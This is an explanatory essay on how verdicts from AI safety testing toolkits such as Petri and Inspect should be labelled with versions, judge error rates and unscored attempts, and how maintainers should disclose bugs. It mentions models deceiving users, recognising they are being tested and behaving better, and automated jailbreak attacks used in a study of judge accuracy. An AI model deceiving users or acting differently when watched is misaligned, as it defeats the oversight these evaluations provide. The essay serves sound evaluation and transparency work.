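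Providers can also change a model without changing its name, and no version number in the toolkit would reflect that. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the collection no longer accepts code for new tests and instead lists them in a register that points to outside copies. Anyone who uses one of these tests has to find out how its developers record changes.

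## Labelling verdicts and disclosing errors in AI safety toolkits

Careful readers can find software versions in a log, but most people who see "no deception found" in a company's safety report or a newspaper will never open one. They need the main conditions next to the verdict, including how often the tool is wrong. Judge models agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time in one 2026 study but did little better than chance in another, so a verdict of "safe" from an AI judge means little without the judge's error rates. If someone later finds a bug in the tool, readers also need to know whether the verdict still holds.

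### What a Petri score means

Petri is a toolkit for testing AI models for bad behaviour. Anthropic developed it and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Each test involves three AI models. The auditor starts from a short instruction called a seed, invents a user and a situation, and talks to the target, which is the model under test. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for behaviours such as flattery. On most scales a higher score is worse. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, a default limit of 30 turns per conversation, and 38 scales.

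Anthropic describes the scores as a way to pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read, but they also feed into judgements about whole models. According to The Decoder, Petri's early uses included evaluations of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and joint work with OpenAI. Researchers can average hundreds of scores into one bar on a chart in a safety report, and a journalist can then summarise the chart as "no deception found".

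*Scorer*, Petri's earlier documentation, defines one scale that covers only a tested model that "intentionally deceives its user at its own initiative". A model that lies because its operator told it to could still get a good score on that scale. The same documentation lists 36 scales, two fewer than Petri has now, so a reader needs to know which version of Petri produced a score as well as how the scale was defined.

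A flawed test can also produce a good score. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to look first at four scales that rate the test itself. They cover whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, the conversation kept repeating itself, the scenario was implausible, or the target realised it was being tested. A target that realises this may behave better than it otherwise would. The guide also warns that judges are "not perfectly calibrated" across scales, and advises comparing runs that used the same scoring instructions instead of relying on a single number.

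### Attempts without a verdict

Petri runs on Inspect, which separates attempts that received a verdict from attempts where scoring failed. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four attempts. One answer is right, one is wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the judge's reply on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the two attempts that received a verdict.

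Missing verdicts can hide bad behaviour. Suppose a judge gives no readable verdict on 10 of 100 conversations and flags none of the other 90. The reported rate is zero, but even if all 90 verdicts are correct, the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. A high rate is more likely if the judge tends to fail on the worst transcripts, for instance because it refuses to discuss them.

Inspect records how many samples went unscored, but it counts them after combining repeated attempts at the same task. If one of two attempts is correct and the other has no verdict, the default method records a perfect score and an unscored count of zero.

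Refusals cause a different problem in tests of dangerous abilities. Inspect labels wrong answers separately from missing ones, which can include refusals, but both count as zero, so the default average doesn't distinguish them. A model that refuses to write a computer virus can therefore get the same score as a model that doesn't know how, even though somebody may later find a way round the refusal.

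### How often judge models agree with people

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a favourable result for AI judges. Three people and two AI models rated 80 samples of other models' reasoning and answers for severity, from 1 to 5. The AI judges gave the same rating as a person 84.7 per cent of the time for reasoning and 86.7 per cent for final answers. People agreed with one another no more often. With only 80 samples, the figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

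*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on harder material. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four AI models, both directly and with automated attacks meant to get round the models' refusals. They kept only responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these harmful, or 22 per cent, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

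The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge was right on 45 per cent of one model's responses to direct requests and 58 per cent of another's.

The two results are compatible. If a judge correctly labels all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 responses but only half of the 100 doubtful ones, its accuracy is 95 per cent overall and 50 per cent on the doubtful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contained only responses that one judge had already mislabelled or flagged. Its judges were also specialised and mostly older models, while *Chain of Risk* used newer general-purpose ones, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from the material. Either way, a team can't assume its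 own judge will be as accurate as the judges in a published paper.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they can make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Separately written programs also often fail on the same inputs.

One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. With so many attempts, at least one false alarm is likely even if they are rare, so a reported success may not mean that the model gave a harmful response. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the first judge missed, which the study could not count because people labelled only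 flagged responses.

### A full label for one verdict

In an invented example, a safety report states: "No deception found in Model A." A full verdict label would give the conditions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Model A, release of 3 June 2026, without tools |
| Behaviour | Deceiving the user without instructions to do so |
| Test | 170 scenarios, one conversation each, up to 30 turns |
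| Versions | Toolkit 3-A; judge is Model J, May 2026 release |
| Threshold | Judge's score of 5 or more out of 10, then confirmation by two human readers |
| Result | Judge flagged 11 of 160 conversations; readers confirmed none |
| Left out | 6 failed scenarios, 4 conversations without a readable verdict |
| Judge's measured errors | Flagged 35 of 500 harmless transcripts; caught 80 of 100 with planted deception |
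| Signs that the model recognised the test | 24 of 160 conversations |
| Not shown | Whether it deceives when instructed to, when using tools, or in longer conversations |

The error rates help a reader interpret the result. This judge flags 7 per cent of harmless transcripts, so an honest model would get about 11 false alarms in 160 conversations on average. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 100,000, so zero flags would have suggested that the judge wasn't working as it had when the team measured it.

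The label also gives enough information to work out how much deception the test could have missed. If the judge and the readers together detect deception in a share *q* of conversations, the chance that they detect none in 160 is

(1 − q)¹⁶⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when *q* is 1.9 per cent. The judge catches about 80 per cent of deceptive conversations, so the true rate could be as high as 1.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 2.3 per cent. Real deception is probably harder to spot than planted deception, which would raise the limit further. The calculation assumes the scenarios are independent and the readers recognise deception when they see it.

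The error rates apply only at the threshold where the team measured them. If the team lowered the threshold from 5 to 3, the judge would probably catch more of the planted cases and raise more false alarms, so the team would need to measure both rates again.

An obvious objection is that nobody will read ten rows, and a newspaper has no room for them. The label therefore needs a short form that is almost as easy to quote as the bare verdict:

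> No deception confirmed in 160 test conversations; a rate of about 2 per cent is still possible (toolkit 3-A, full label attached).

A toolkit could print this sentence by default instead of a score alone. Many users of the fMRI programs kept the default threshold, and many toolkit users would probably copy the default wording. The qualification would then appear unless writers deleted it, whereas now they have to remember to add it. Some will delete it, but anyone who doubts the shortened version can still look up the full label.

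### What an error notice should contain

Labels also make it possible to trace results when somebody finds a fault. Petri's auditor can take back part of a conversation and try a different approach, and the judge is supposed to read the abandoned branches as well as the final one. Suppose the maintainers of the invented toolkit discover that version 3-A sent the judge only the final branch. Their notice could read as follows:

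| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and dates | 3-A, from 4 March to 20 July 2026; repaired in 4-A |
| When the maintainers learned of it | 9 July 2026, from a user |
| What was wrong | The judge did not see abandoned branches |
| Direction | Models could look more honest than they were |
| Size | Of 400 rescored transcripts, 14 went from unflagged to flagged and none the other way |
| How to check a result | If the log shows version 3-A and any abandoned branch, rescore it with 4-A |
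| Model A | Corrected: rescored from saved transcripts, still no confirmed deception |
| Model B | Unaffected: no abandoned branches |
| Model C | Rerun: some transcripts were missing |
| Model D | Unresolved: transcripts deleted, model withdrawn |

The last four rows follow the example of the gravitational-wave astronomers, who listed the status of each analysis. The "unresolved" category is important because without it readers may assume that a result missing from the list is sound. The instructions for checking matter too, because Petri's users can rescore a saved log, possibly in minutes, without running the auditor or the target again.

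Maintainers can tell users about an error in several ways:

| Method | Whom it reaches | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | Nobody | Wrong results stay in use | AFNI's repair in 2015 |
| Changelog line | People who read release notes | Often omits the effect on old results | Inspect's scoring repairs in October 2026 |
| Dated notice | Visitors to the project's website | Misses people who quote an old figure | METR's correction in March 2026 |
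| Direct message | Users the maintainers know | Misses everyone else | Johns Hopkins's faxes and e-mails in 2002 |
| Journal correction | Readers of one paper | Slow, and covers only that paper | The addendum to the NMR protocol |

A dated notice is the best place for the full account because it has a permanent address that the changelog line, the messages and any journal correction can link to. None of these reaches a researcher who installed the toolkit a year ago and has stopped following its news. The toolkit could warn that person by checking an online list of known errors each time it starts, but only if the installed version already has this feature.

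Published papers may need a full reanalysis as well as a notice, as the air-pollution studies did after the S-PLUS error.

### The National Academies' report and its own correction

Journals, too, have long struggled to get corrections to readers. In September 2021 *Scientific Reports* published a paper claiming that an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea. It published a critique of the data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the paper until April 2025, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Retractions in the Retraction Watch database come about 2.4 years after publication on average, according to Wen (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Nature*.

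The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, published recommendations on 24 November 2026. Their report, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, sets target times for journals, which the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* summarises:

1. Within 4 weeks of learning of a concern, the editors should have assessed it.
2. Within 12 weeks, they should have published a final or interim notice, or be deciding what to do.
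3. Within 25 weeks, they should have resolved most cases.

The committee wants scientists to treat corrections as a normal part of research. It also wants editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct inquiry, which has to consider intent and takes longer. According to Wen, the committee also asks journals to disclose when they learned of a problem and to look for errors without waiting for complaints, and asks research institutions to publish an e-mail address for reporting concerns. C. K. Gunsalus, a specialist in research ethics, thought the timetable was sensible but warned that some of the other recommendations restate norms that are hard to enforce.

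Most of this would suit a safety toolkit, except the 25 weeks. A company may decide whether to release an AI model within weeks of testing it, so a correction that took that long could come too late to affect the decision. Toolkit maintainers could publish an interim notice within days to identify the version in doubt, even before they know the size of the error.

The Academies soon had to correct their own report. They had planned to release it on 19 November, but announced on the event page for *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* that publication was "temporarily paused", without giving a reason. Blizovsky reports that *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. On 23 November, the Academies explained in their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) that some citations had the wrong first names for authors, but that the cited works were real and supported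 the text. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody had repeated the citation check.

This error notice does well to describe the fault, its effect, its cause and the repair, and it came within days. But it mentions only "a limited number" of wrong citations and doesn't list them, so readers can't easily check the claim that the errors were harmless. The Academies also ran an AI-detection tool over the text, which flagged nothing, but this is weaker evidence than their check of every citation because such tools can miss machine-written text. Programmers would recognise the cause, since they rerun their tests after every change because an earlier pass doesn't cover the new code.

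### Reputation, false alarms and labour

Randy Schekman, the biologist who chaired the Academies' committee, said that authors face a huge psychological barrier when they have to correct honest mistakes. Some evidence suggests that the penalty is smaller than they fear. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations to researchers' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year compared with similar papers by others, but the loss disappeared when the researchers had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having made more innocent mistakes. The study also measured citations to papers, not trust in software, so it supports disclosure but does not prove that maintainers would lose nothing.

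Opponents can also misuse a disclosure. After the Johns Hopkins group announced its error, a trade newspaper's headline presented the announcement as an admission by the EPA. A notice that opens with the size of the change makes such distortions easier to rebut.

Scientists disagree about how much notices on flawed papers achieve. Jennifer Byrne, who studies unreliable research, told The Scientist that "without any flags, all of the literature looks clean". Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter, replied that researchers move on from bad studies, though he supports editorial notes on them. His argument is weaker for shared software, because people who move on from one wrong result may get another from the same program.

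Users would stop reading notices if maintainers sent too many. Maintainers could reserve them for errors that change a score or verdict and leave spelling mistakes and new features to the changelog. They should also confirm a suspected error before announcing its effect, because many AI-written bug reports turn out to be wrong.

Measuring an error's effect takes work, but maintainers can often judge its urgency from a sample. If they rescore 100 randomly chosen transcripts and no verdict changes, the true share of changed verdicts is probably below 3 per cent. A short notice may then be enough, though a rare change could still matter if it concerns a very dangerous ability.

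An AI company reporting its own test results has good reason to publicise the repair of a bug that made its model look dangerous, but it gains from staying silent about a bug that made the model look safe. Outsiders may not have the transcripts to check. The toolkit's maintainers should therefore publish a notice of the bug themselves and ask every company with an affected result to state that result's status. Independent maintainers have less to lose by doing this than a company that both maintains the toolkit and sells a model tested with it.
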